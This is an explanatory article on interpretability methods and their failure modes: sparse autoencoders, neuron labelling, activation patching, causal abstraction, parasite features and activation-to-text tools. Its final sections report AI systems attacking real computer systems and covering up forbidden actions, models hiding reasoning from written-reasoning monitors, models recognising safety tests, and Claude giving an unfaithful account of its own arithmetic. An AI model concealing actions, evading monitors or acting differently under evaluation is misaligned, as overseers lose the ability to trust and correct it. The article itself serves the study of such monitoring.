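entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Here, p₁ is the first token's share of the feature's total activity, p₂ is the second's, and so on. A feature that responds only to "bank" has an entropy of zero, and entropy rises as a feature responds to more tokens. Entropy increased in later layers of trained networks, as one would expect if features there represent more abstract ideas, but it stayed low in random networks.

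The experiment by Heap and colleagues shows that a high average score doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found learned features. They say explicitly that it doesn't show that autoencoders fail to find such features in trained networks, and they cite a study of chess in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. If a company reports that 90% of its features have accurate descriptions, it has shown that the features can be described, but it would need to compare them with features from a random network before crediting them to training.

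### One word replaced by a synonym

An explanation of how a network handles a sentence should usually stay much the same when someone rewords the sentence without changing its meaning. Ladner and Althoff tested this in five families of open models. They made several versions of each of a set of Wikipedia sentences by replacing one word with a synonym, and recorded the range of activations these versions produced at a later word. They then searched that range by computer for the point where the autoencoder's or transcoder's 20 strongest features differed most from the original ones.

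They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index:

overlap = features in both sets ÷ features in either set

An overlap of 1 means the same 20 features, and 0 means that none are shared. These are the results for two of the models:

| Model | Replacement | Overlap in the worst layer | Average over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2 | transcoder | 0.70 | 0.79 |
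| Gemma 2 2B | autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 2 2B | transcoder | 0.46 | 0.57 |

An overlap of 0.27 means eight or nine of the 20 features remained, and 0.62 means about 15 did. Neither type of replacement was consistently more stable. When Ladner and Althoff allowed synonyms for all the earlier content words, the worst overlap for the GPT-2 autoencoder fell to 0.06.

These figures describe the worst case the search found, not the effect of a typical synonym. The range can also include combinations of activations that no real sentence would produce. Some of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself. Its next-token prediction changed for 21% of the versions with one synonym, and a faithful explanation should change when the computation does.

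Stability alone would be a poor goal. Ladner and Althoff point out that a replacement with the same active features for every input would have a perfect overlap of 1 but explain nothing. They therefore also calculated how far a replacement's output could be from the correct values anywhere in the range. For GPT-2, this error was larger in later layers.

Retraining GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder to keep its worst-case error low cut the largest error that couldn't be ruled out by about 90%. The new autoencoder also had 81% fewer active features, which makes it easier to read. But only two or three of the 20 strongest features could be proven to stay among the strongest whenever a word is replaced by a synonym. More may stay in practice, since the proof counts a feature only if nothing in the range it covers could displace that feature.

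Ladner and Althoff think the remaining instability probably comes from GPT-2 itself. That is plausible, but GPT-2's prediction stayed the same for the other 79% of the versions. Either GPT-2's internal steps often change without affecting its prediction, or the retrained autoencoder still exaggerates the change.

### Reading the neurons instead

Researchers could avoid these reconstruction errors by explaining the network's own neurons. Many gave up on this because they believed that a network with more concepts than neurons mixes unrelated concepts in the same neurons, which is called superposition. An autoencoder is supposed to separate these concepts.

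This belief came partly from InceptionV1, an image network in which almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. Cammarata helped find the early evidence for superposition but now rejects it. He reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data. He concludes that researchers can study networks directly instead of training a second model to untangle them.

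In Goodfire's *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this on the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. Given a neuron's description, another model could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced it with activations simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that a simulation could have repaired.

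Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that neurons used to look confusing partly because researchers mostly studied what makes a neuron fire, not what it adds to the output. For example, one neuron in a Llama model responds to two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about a password-cracking program and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases, the neuron pushes the model toward the answer "John". Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

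Ameisen and colleagues, however, had found that transcoder features did substantially better than the strongest neurons of their 18-layer model on automated tests of readability. This doesn't directly conflict with Goodfire's results, because the model was older and Goodfire's descriptions come from more elaborate experiments.

testingthewaters replied to Goodfire that the results depend on which texts the researchers examined. The post asks what happens with nonsense, with patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, and with prompts designed to get around its safety training. This is the problem Friedman and colleagues found with brackets, since a description can work on ordinary text and fail on the unusual inputs that an inspector cares about most. The post also proposes a simple test: whether an explanation predicts the model's behavior better than just reading the prompt does.

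The 92.2% figure also depends on which neurons Tigges and colleagues counted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts and also to one shared expert that handles every token. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculated that including it raises the share of active neurons the model keeps under their rule from 7.8% to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked the shared expert's neurons with the others instead of keeping them all, the model needed 12% of its active neurons to stay within the same rise in loss.

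inneratom-ai then tested 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Those neurons are at least part of the network, with no reconstruction error to account for. Nobody can read 286,000 descriptions for every token, though, so researchers would still have to decide which neurons to leave out of an explanation.

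## Do experiments on a network's internals settle which explanation is true?

Researchers can test an explanation with interventions, whether they study a network's own neurons or a replacement model. These tests are harder to pass than a comparison of ordinary outputs, because an explanation with the wrong intermediate steps often predicts the wrong result for an intervention. But very different explanations of the same network can pass, and some describe steps the network never takes in normal operation.

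### Activation patching

In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of a network into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several other names for it, including interchange intervention and causal tracing. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a language model that knows where landmarks are:

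1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save the activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace one component's activations with the saved ones.

If the model now answers "Paris", that component matters for recalling the location.

Researchers can patch inputs in the same way. Take two runs of the toy network on ordinary data, one with A and D on and C off, the other with A and D off and C on. The output is on in both. This table shows what happens when someone copies a single input from the run with C on into the run with C off:

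| Input copied | Network's output | Summary 1: "it outputs D" | Summary 2: "it outputs A, reversed when C is on" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | on | on | off (wrong) |
| D | off | off | on (wrong) |
| C | off | on (wrong) | off |

Copying A alone is enough to show that Summary 2 names the wrong cause.

Patching the D neuron might not have revealed the mistake. A and D always match on ordinary data, so someone who believed Summary 2 could label the neuron "the A neuron" and correctly predict the result of every patch to a run in which C was off.

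### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used these interventions to compare a network with a complete algorithm. The method has five steps:

1. Write the explanation as an algorithm with at least one intermediate result.
2. Choose the activations that are supposed to hold this result.
3. Pick two inputs, a base and a source. Run the algorithm on the base, but use the intermediate result from the source.
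4. Run the network on the base, but use the chosen activations from the source.
5. Compare the two outputs, then repeat with other pairs of inputs.

If the outputs match for every pair, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, and researchers often say that the network "implements" it. The share of pairs for which they match is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

One algorithm for the toy network checks whether D and C are both on, then turns the output on if at least one of them is on and the check's result is no. The Both neuron should hold that result. Suppose the base has only D on and the source has both on. If the source's result replaces the base's, the algorithm's output is off. With the Both neuron set to 1, the network's output is 1 + 0 − 2 = −1, which also counts as off if "on" means anything above 0.5. The outputs match for all 16 combinations of base and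 source, so the accuracy is 100%.

In a large network, the result may not be stored in any single neuron. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, which converts the activations to new coordinates before the swap and back afterwards. A method called distributed alignment search (DAS) trains this map to make the outputs match as often as possible. The map is usually a rotation, so each new coordinate corresponds to a direction in the space of activations.

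### Many explanations that pass

The toy network also matches a different algorithm, which checks for D without C, checks for C without D, and turns the output on if either is true. The two-neuron network in the first section works this way, but the toy network adds D and C and then corrects for the overlap. To test the different algorithm on the toy network, a researcher can subtract the Both neuron's activation from the D neuron's to get an amount of "D without C", then swap that amount between runs. The outputs again match for all 16 combinations, so a researcher who had tried only this algorithm would have found a perfect match with the wrong explanation.

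Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that pass in networks small enough to search thoroughly. One of these networks had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed the same rule as the toy network: on if exactly one of two inputs is on. They searched it in two ways:

- Starting with circuits, they found 85 parts of the network that give the right outputs on their own. The neurons in each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations as logic gates such as "and" and "or", which makes 45,543 explanations.
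- Starting with algorithms, they tested two candidates. Both had perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network's activations.

Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid match between an algorithm and the activations, and none had exactly one interpretation of its circuits. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

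These counts overstate how much the explanations disagree about the algorithm, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different sets of neurons as two incompatible explanations. They acknowledge that language models may be different, but they think someone would have to show why the problem disappears at larger scales. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't solve the problem in their experiments.

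Having several valid explanations isn't always a problem. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. An engineer who only wants to control a network could use any explanation that works, but an inspector who wants to know how the network reaches its decisions could get thousands of conflicting answers, all with perfect scores.

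### Maps that can match anything

The more complicated an alignment map may be, the easier it is to find a match. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any limit on the map, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task. The proof has five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as sentences can.
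- Every layer's activations differ for different inputs, so no information about the input is lost.
- At every layer, some set of activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly speaking, the activations still identify the input, so a complicated enough map can store the algorithm's answer for each input and supply activations that make the network output it. The map then causes the match, and the network could be doing something else.

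Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on Pythia language models, using the task of completing sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The models can't do this with random weights, but a nonlinear map still gave an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in a trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own performance. That seems to favor linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring them.

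New data can reveal some of these false matches. Accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names absent from the map's training data. The map had apparently memorized facts about particular names, much as a large probe can memorize random labels.

### A pathway that is normally dormant

Restricting the map to a single direction doesn't remove the danger. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny network that copies its input, x, to its output through three neurons:

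- Neuron 1 = x
- Neuron 2 = 0
- Neuron 3 = x
- Output = 0 × Neuron 1 + 2 × Neuron 2 + 1 × Neuron 3

Neuron 1 is disconnected, because its activation has no effect on the output. Neuron 2 is dormant, because its activation could affect the output but is always zero. Only Neuron 3 carries the input to the output.

Suppose someone patches activations from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. Before patching, the activations are (5, 0, 5) in the x = 5 run and (1, 0, 1) in the x = 1 run.

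| What is patched | Activations after patching | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Neurons 1 and 2, each in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction halfway between Neurons 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

To patch along a direction, researchers replace only the part of the activations that lies along it. Neuron 1 differs by 4 between the runs, so patching along the halfway direction adds 2 to Neuron 1 and 2 to Neuron 2. This turns on Neuron 2, which was dormant, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works as well as patching Neuron 3, although neither Neuron 1 nor Neuron 2 carries the signal in a normal run.

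Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 on the task with Mary and John. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, which should make the model prefer the wrong name. In the table, a 100% drop means the model no longer preferred the right name on average, and a larger drop means it preferred the wrong one.

| What they patched | Drop in preference for the right name | Answers switched to the wrong name |
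|---|---|---|
| A whole layer of neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the running total that passes through the network | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole layer slightly helped the model, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the preference. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of the effect. The direction in the running total kept most of its effect in the same test, and Makelov and colleagues consider it a faithful representation of the order of the names.

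### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call the misleading direction an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term and see such cases as discoveries about how networks spread information across neurons. They apply the test of removing the disconnected part to Neuron 3, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The direction (0, −1, 2) is disconnected because it has no effect on the output (2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0), and Neuron 3's direction partly overlaps with it. Removing the overlap leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that direction gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the right answer.

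The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1, and stretching the shortened direction to that length makes the output 5 again. But the same is true of the misleading direction, so the test can't separate the two in this tiny network. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the three neurons' coordinates could make the halfway direction take Neuron 3's role. In a real model, they argue, such a rotation would have to mix different components.

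Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak, because the patch changed only 4.2% of the answers. They regard this as a failure to find anything. They warn that a large drop in preference can leave behavior unchanged. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference drops by about half, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, so three patches like this could change it.

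The two teams largely agree about GPT-2. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and also found an accuracy of about 4% in the layer of neurons, compared with 70% in the running total. They disagree mostly about what an explanation is for. Someone can use a dormant pathway to steer a network, but an explanation based on that pathway is false when nobody is steering.

### Parasite features

A patch can also mislead without activating anything dormant. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) begin with a language model that uses "is" after "the key" and "are" after "the keys". A direction in its activations controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. They imagine adding one neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but whose output connects to nothing, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one.

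An alignment map can link the extra neuron to the verb direction, so that swapping "man" for "woman" changes "is" to "are". The model has no rule that women take plural verbs, but the intervention makes it look as if it does. The same thing can happen in real models without an extra neuron, because their activations often contain information the models don't use for the task, as the probing experiments showed.

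The definitions have three parts:

- A discriminative direction separates inputs by some property. Inputs with the property all score above a threshold t, and inputs without it all score below −t.
- A steering direction controls an output. Activations above a threshold s give one output, and activations below −s give the other.
- A parasite feature is a link that an alignment map makes between a discriminative direction and a steering direction that are causally independent in the network.

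Causal independence is hard to define for a network. Sutter and colleagues suggest two conditions that should generally be enough to establish it: the two properties are unrelated in the training data, and moving along the discriminative direction doesn't change the point at which moving along the steering direction switches the output.

They prove that a suitable linear map exists if the two directions aren't parallel and:

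gap ÷ spread > (m + s) ÷ 2t

Here, the gap is the shortest distance from any activation to a steering threshold, the spread is how much inputs of the same kind vary along the discriminative direction, and m is the largest value along the steering direction. Suppose every sentence has a value of −1 along the verb direction and the threshold s is 0.5, so the gap is 0.5. If sentences about men score between −1.1 and −0.9 for gender and sentences about women score between 0.9 and 1.1, the spread is 0.2, and t can be 0.8. The left side is 2.5 and the right side is about 0.94, so the condition holds. A map that adds the difference in gender to the verb direction moves a sentence about a man from −1 to about +1, well into the plural region. Rotations can also produce parasite features, under stricter conditions.

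### Gender, addition and sentiment

Sutter and colleagues looked for such features in real models, using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two of the new coordinates. In Pythia-1b, this made the subject's gender control the verb's number. When they repeated the experiment in Qwen2-1.5b, the best intervention multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17, compared with about 8 for a rotation alone. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map multiplied the odds by roughly 12.

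Nobody would seriously propose the gender rule, and the model's ordinary outputs would refute it. Two-digit addition is a more worrying case, because the proposed explanation is plausible. A model might add the ones digits, record whether to carry a one, and then add the tens digits. If so, replacing the "carry" result in 27 + 64 with the "no carry" result from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

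Llama 3.1 8B gets more than 99% of these sums right. Rotations had failed to find a carry feature in it, but the slightly more flexible map seemed to succeed. Three checks suggest that it had found a parasite:

- Plot the outputs. Sutter and colleagues moved activations to many points in the map's two-dimensional space and recorded the answers. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answers changed along the other. For genuine agreement between subject and verb, the singular and plural sentences were already in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.
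- Try an absurd target. The same kind of map could make the carry distinction change the answer by any number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10, with at least 96.6% accuracy for each. No sensible method of addition would do this.
- Remove the directions. Erasing the two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Erasing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%.

None of these checks shows that the model has no carry step. It may represent the carry in a way that a linear map can't find. The removal check is also less conclusive than it looks, since other parts of a network can make up for what researchers remove.

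Testing on new examples revealed the false matches for unfamiliar names, but it doesn't reliably reveal parasites. In another experiment, Llama classified sentences such as "The movie was excellent and superb" as positive or negative. The researchers trained a map to make the topic, entertainment or food, control the answer. On sentences whose nouns and adjectives were all new, swapping the topic still made the intended answer about 37 times more probable relative to the other one.

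### When removing a cause changes nothing

Interventions can also miss real causes. Suppose two people throw rocks at a bottle, and either rock would have broken it. Taking away one rock changes nothing, because the other still breaks the bottle. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interventions on networks systematically miss causes like these, and that such redundancy is very common in trained networks.

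Suppose a network has two neurons that are both on when D is on, and an output that is on if either neuron is. When D is on, switching off one neuron doesn't change the output, so a researcher who tests them one at a time may conclude that neither matters. But switching off both turns the output off. When D is off, switching on either neuron turns the output on, which suggests that each one matters.

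*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore distinguishes removing a component, which tests whether it is necessary, from patching it into a run that lacks the relevant information, which tests whether it is sufficient. In this example, each neuron is sufficient, but neither is necessary.

Because of redundancy, a failed patch also doesn't show that the patched neuron lacked the relevant information. If someone patches one of the two neurons from a run with D off into a run with D on, the output stays on because the other neuron also encodes D. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, says that an unchanged output means the information was encoded elsewhere, but in this case the patched neuron encoded it too.

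Sometimes the backup becomes active only after the removal. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed one attention layer from a language model, another layer compensated. A small drop in accuracy after a removal, like the one in the addition experiment, is therefore weak evidence that the model wasn't using the removed part.

Changing several components together can help, but the number of combinations grows quickly. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much researchers miss by patching one location at a time in an idealized case where the effects combine in a cubic formula. They can't detect 30.0% of the dimensions along which the formula can vary when there are two locations, or 71.4% when there are five.

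### What a passed test establishes

A successful patch shows that a particular change to the activations can produce a particular change in the output, at least for the inputs tested. That is enough to steer the network in similar cases. It also rules out explanations that predicted a different result, as copying A ruled out Summary 2. But it doesn't show that the network computes its output the same way without the patch, or that no other explanation would pass the same test.

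An average score can hide where an explanation fails. Suppose someone tests Summary 1 by swapping the D neuron's activation between all possible inputs to the toy network. The interchange intervention accuracy is 75% overall, but it is 100% when C is off in the base input and 50% when C is on, so all the failures occur when C is on. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes splitting the inputs in this way so that researchers can report where an explanation works and what its failures have in common.

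Researchers also need to state their assumptions. *Position* (2026) lists common assumptions behind activation patching, such as that the chosen components include every causal pathway and that the measured behavior reflects the cause of interest. Researchers who claim that a network "implements" an algorithm should therefore report the kind of alignment map used, the range of inputs tested and the results for a random network. The claim is much stronger if the same map fails on absurd targets and the outputs can't be restored by some other route. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether a perfect score reflects the network's own algorithm or was made possible by the map.

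## Do written descriptions of a network's internals say what it does?

Probes, autoencoders and interventions produce numbers, which somebody has to describe in words before most people can use them. The description may be a two-word label for a neuron or a paragraph about a single list of activations. Either can be wrong even if the measurements are sound.

### How a neuron gets its label

To label a neuron, researchers run the network on a large collection of texts or images, pick out the ones that activate the neuron most, and look for something they share. They label an autoencoder's features the same way. People used to do this by hand, but an autoencoder can have millions of features, so researchers now mostly use language models. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes one such pipeline.

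Bills and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, set the pattern at OpenAI:

1. GPT-4 reads passages that show the neuron's activation on each word, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 then sees only the description and predicts the neuron's activations on other passages.
3. The description's score depends on how well the predictions match the real activations, with 1 for a perfect match.

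They did this for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Just over 1,000 descriptions, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8.

The examples that activate a neuron most strongly can be unrepresentative of what it responds to. Cammarata recalls a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Suppose such a neuron has an activation of 9 or 10 on each of 100 pictures of cats and 4 on each of 2,000 pictures of cars. The top 20 pictures would all show cats, so the label would be "cat faces", although cars would account for almost 90% of the neuron's total activation.

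### One BERT neuron, several meanings

Looking at more examples doesn't help much if they all come from the same source. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) labeled neurons in BERT using several collections of text, including Wikipedia, books and questions from Quora. The sentences that most strongly activated a neuron often had an obvious theme within one collection, but could have a different theme in another. Two researchers using different collections could therefore give the same neuron convincing but incompatible labels. The same happened with directions that combine several neurons.

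A comparison with geography helps explain this. The northernmost towns in Italy are in the Alps, and many of their residents speak German. Someone who saw only a list of those towns might decide that "north" means "mountainous and German-speaking". The northernmost towns in Brazil are near the equator, so a list of them would suggest a different meaning. Each list has a theme because neighboring towns tend to be alike, but neither theme is what "north" means.

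BERT gives sentences with related meanings similar activations, and each dataset covers only a small part of the possible sentences. The sentences in a dataset that activate a neuron most strongly are therefore often alike, whatever the neuron does. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing a neuron's label on several datasets.

### Testing a label's predictions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues (2023) treat a neuron's label as two separate claims. The first is that the neuron activates on all the inputs that fit the label and no others. The second is that the neuron carries this information to the output, so changing its activation should change the output accordingly.

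Suppose someone who has seen only ordinary data labels the toy network's D neuron "responds to A". On ordinary data, the label passes the first test perfectly. Across all eight inputs, A is on in four and the neuron is active in four, but only two inputs have both. The label is therefore wrong for half of the inputs with A on and misses half of the neuron's activity. It can also fail the second test, because copying the neuron's activation from a run with A on into a run with A off changes nothing if D was the same in both.

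Huang and colleagues applied both tests to the labels GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates, and changing the neurons had little or none of the effect the labels implied.

Newer methods do better. The Goodfire descriptions, which could substitute for much of a neuron's activity, came from AI agents that ran tests on each neuron instead of only reading the examples that activated it most.

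### How many examples does a label need?

A label can also pass a test by luck. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how large this risk is when a method picks the best-matching label from a fixed list. They treat labeling as the reverse of machine learning, because it looks for a human concept that fits part of a network rather than a network that fits human concepts.

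Suppose the measure of fit is accuracy, the share of images on which the neuron is active exactly when the concept is present. With n test images and k concepts on the list, this holds for every concept at once with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

difference between measured and true accuracy ≤ √(ln(2k/δ) ÷ 2n)

For 10,000 images, 1,000 concepts and δ = 0.05, the limit is 2.3 percentage points. The chosen label is then at most 4.6 points less accurate than the best one on the list.

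Rare concepts need far more images if researchers use AUROC, which they also use to evaluate probes. The 2n in the formula becomes 2n × ρ(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of images that contain the concept. With the same 10,000 images, the limit is 0.11 for a concept in 5% of them and 0.73 for a concept in 0.1% of them. Because the score runs from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.73 is too large to be useful.

In simulations by Yan and colleagues, accuracy was the measure that needed the fewest images, even for a rare concept. But a poor label can still score high on accuracy. In one simulation, the neuron was active on 5% of images and the concept appeared in 0.1%. The label was about 95% accurate, although only 1.8% of the images that activated the neuron contained the concept. A label for something that never appeared would also have been 95% accurate, because the neuron was inactive on 95% of images.

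The guarantee assumes that the test images are a random sample of the images that matter, so it doesn't cover a different collection of images. Moving to a different collection of data caused the trouble with BERT. Yan and colleagues imagine a network for chest X-rays with a neuron labeled "lung opacity" that actually responds to a hospital's markings. If the opacity and the markings always occur together in the sample, testing more X-rays from the same hospitals would not reveal the mistake.

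Yan and colleagues also show how to measure how much a label depends on the particular test images. They resample those images many times and repeat the labeling on each sample. This gives a set of candidate labels with a guaranteed probability of containing the right one.

### How a model explained its own addition

Asking a language model how it reached an answer would be easier, but Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) shows why its reply may not help. Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how, it described the method schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, then add the tens.

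The researchers' attribution graph showed two other processes running side by side, neither of which carries a one. One group of features estimated the sum at roughly 92. Another combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to get an exact last digit of 5. Together, these are enough to give the answer. For example, if the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, the only number in that range ending in 5 is 95.

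The graph comes from a replacement model, which can introduce errors, and it covers one short sum that Haiku answered without written working. But if the graph is right, Haiku's explanation describes a correct way to add that Haiku didn't use. An engineer who believed the explanation might waste time looking for a carrying step to repair.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations, but had to find its own way to calculate the answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives more general reasons to doubt models' explanations of themselves. A model generates an explanation by the same process as any other text, without access to how it produced its answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer, and models tend to invent facts and agree with their users.

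The first of these reasons may be too strong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite an experiment in which models could sometimes report a concept that researchers had added to their activations. So models may have some access to their own activations, even if they don't reliably use it in their ordinary explanations.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt the usual test of such explanations, which is to remove the words cited in an explanation and see whether the answer changes. The answer may stay the same because the model can use general knowledge instead, or it may change just because a comma is missing. They suggest treating a model's explanation as an argument that people can assess. For example, a doctor can check whether the cited evidence supports a diagnosis, even if that evidence didn't lead the model to it.

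### Translating activations into sentences

Some newer tools are language models trained to describe activations directly. One of these, the activation oracle, answers questions about them. Researchers insert the activations into the oracle's input, where a word would normally go, and add a question such as "What language is this text in?" They train it on examples for which they already know the answer, often because the text that produced the activations contained an instruction that determines it.

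However, the question can contain a hint for the oracle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that rewording a question could raise or lower their scores by about 10%. When they asked one oracle about a request for help with bypassing electronic locks, it produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

The natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built, in which one copy of a model describes activations and a second copy rebuilds them, don't need a question or a known answer. Anthropic considers a description good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. The researchers measure this with:

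share captured = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance from the mean activations)

In the first stage of training, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Training both copies on these guesses is enough to capture 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations. In the second stage, the copy that writes descriptions learns by trial and error, with a higher reward for descriptions that the other copy can turn back into the right activations. This stage roughly doubles the share of variation captured.

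Neither the reward nor the formula requires a description to be true. If two people agreed that "wheat" means D is on and "barley" means C is on, one could write a note about cereals and the other could use it to recover the toy network's activations exactly.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by shuffling the points in a description, paraphrasing it or translating it into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so they found little sign of a code that depended on the exact wording. But a false statement can still carry information after translation.

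An experiment on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B shows that an accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. Researchers trained one autoencoder from ordinary guesses and another from guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. The two captured almost the same share of the variation, 70% and 68%, but only 7.6% of the first one's statements and 0.7% of the second one's were true of the text. These last two figures might be higher for a larger model with more training data.

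### How much of the text is true?

Researchers can check some of a description's claims against the text the model was reading. When they did this with descriptions for Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were correct, compared with 28% of claims that named a person, work or other entity and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged the claims and sometimes made mistakes. The share of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

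Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighboring words are more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also usually harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference is too noisy to tell whether a particular claim is true.

These checks cover only claims about the text. A claim that the model is planning a rhyme or suspects a trick needs another kind of test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited descriptions and looked at the effect on the model. Opus 4.6 usually ended one couplet with "rabbit". They changed the description's references from rabbits to mice, rebuilt the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. When they added enough of this difference, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended with "mouse" or "house", but the change worked only about half the time.

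A second experiment is more informative because the edit didn't mention the intended output. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common and worked better than adding a random direction. This suggests that the description contained information that influenced the choice. But the model's behavior in this setting was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

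Evidence can also come from outside the model. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Descriptions of its activations referred to Russian well before the reply contained any, as though the user were a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

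### Why Anthropic uses these tools

Lindsey gives two main reasons for reading models' activations despite such errors. First, models may reveal less of their reasoning in what they write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Second, AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigations of these incidents often depend on what was happening inside the model when it acted.

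Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

Models may behave differently if they recognize a safety test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of recognition in written descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations. In 10 of 16 evaluations, they found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested, so the descriptions added evidence that was missing from what it wrote. For comparison, they found signs in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

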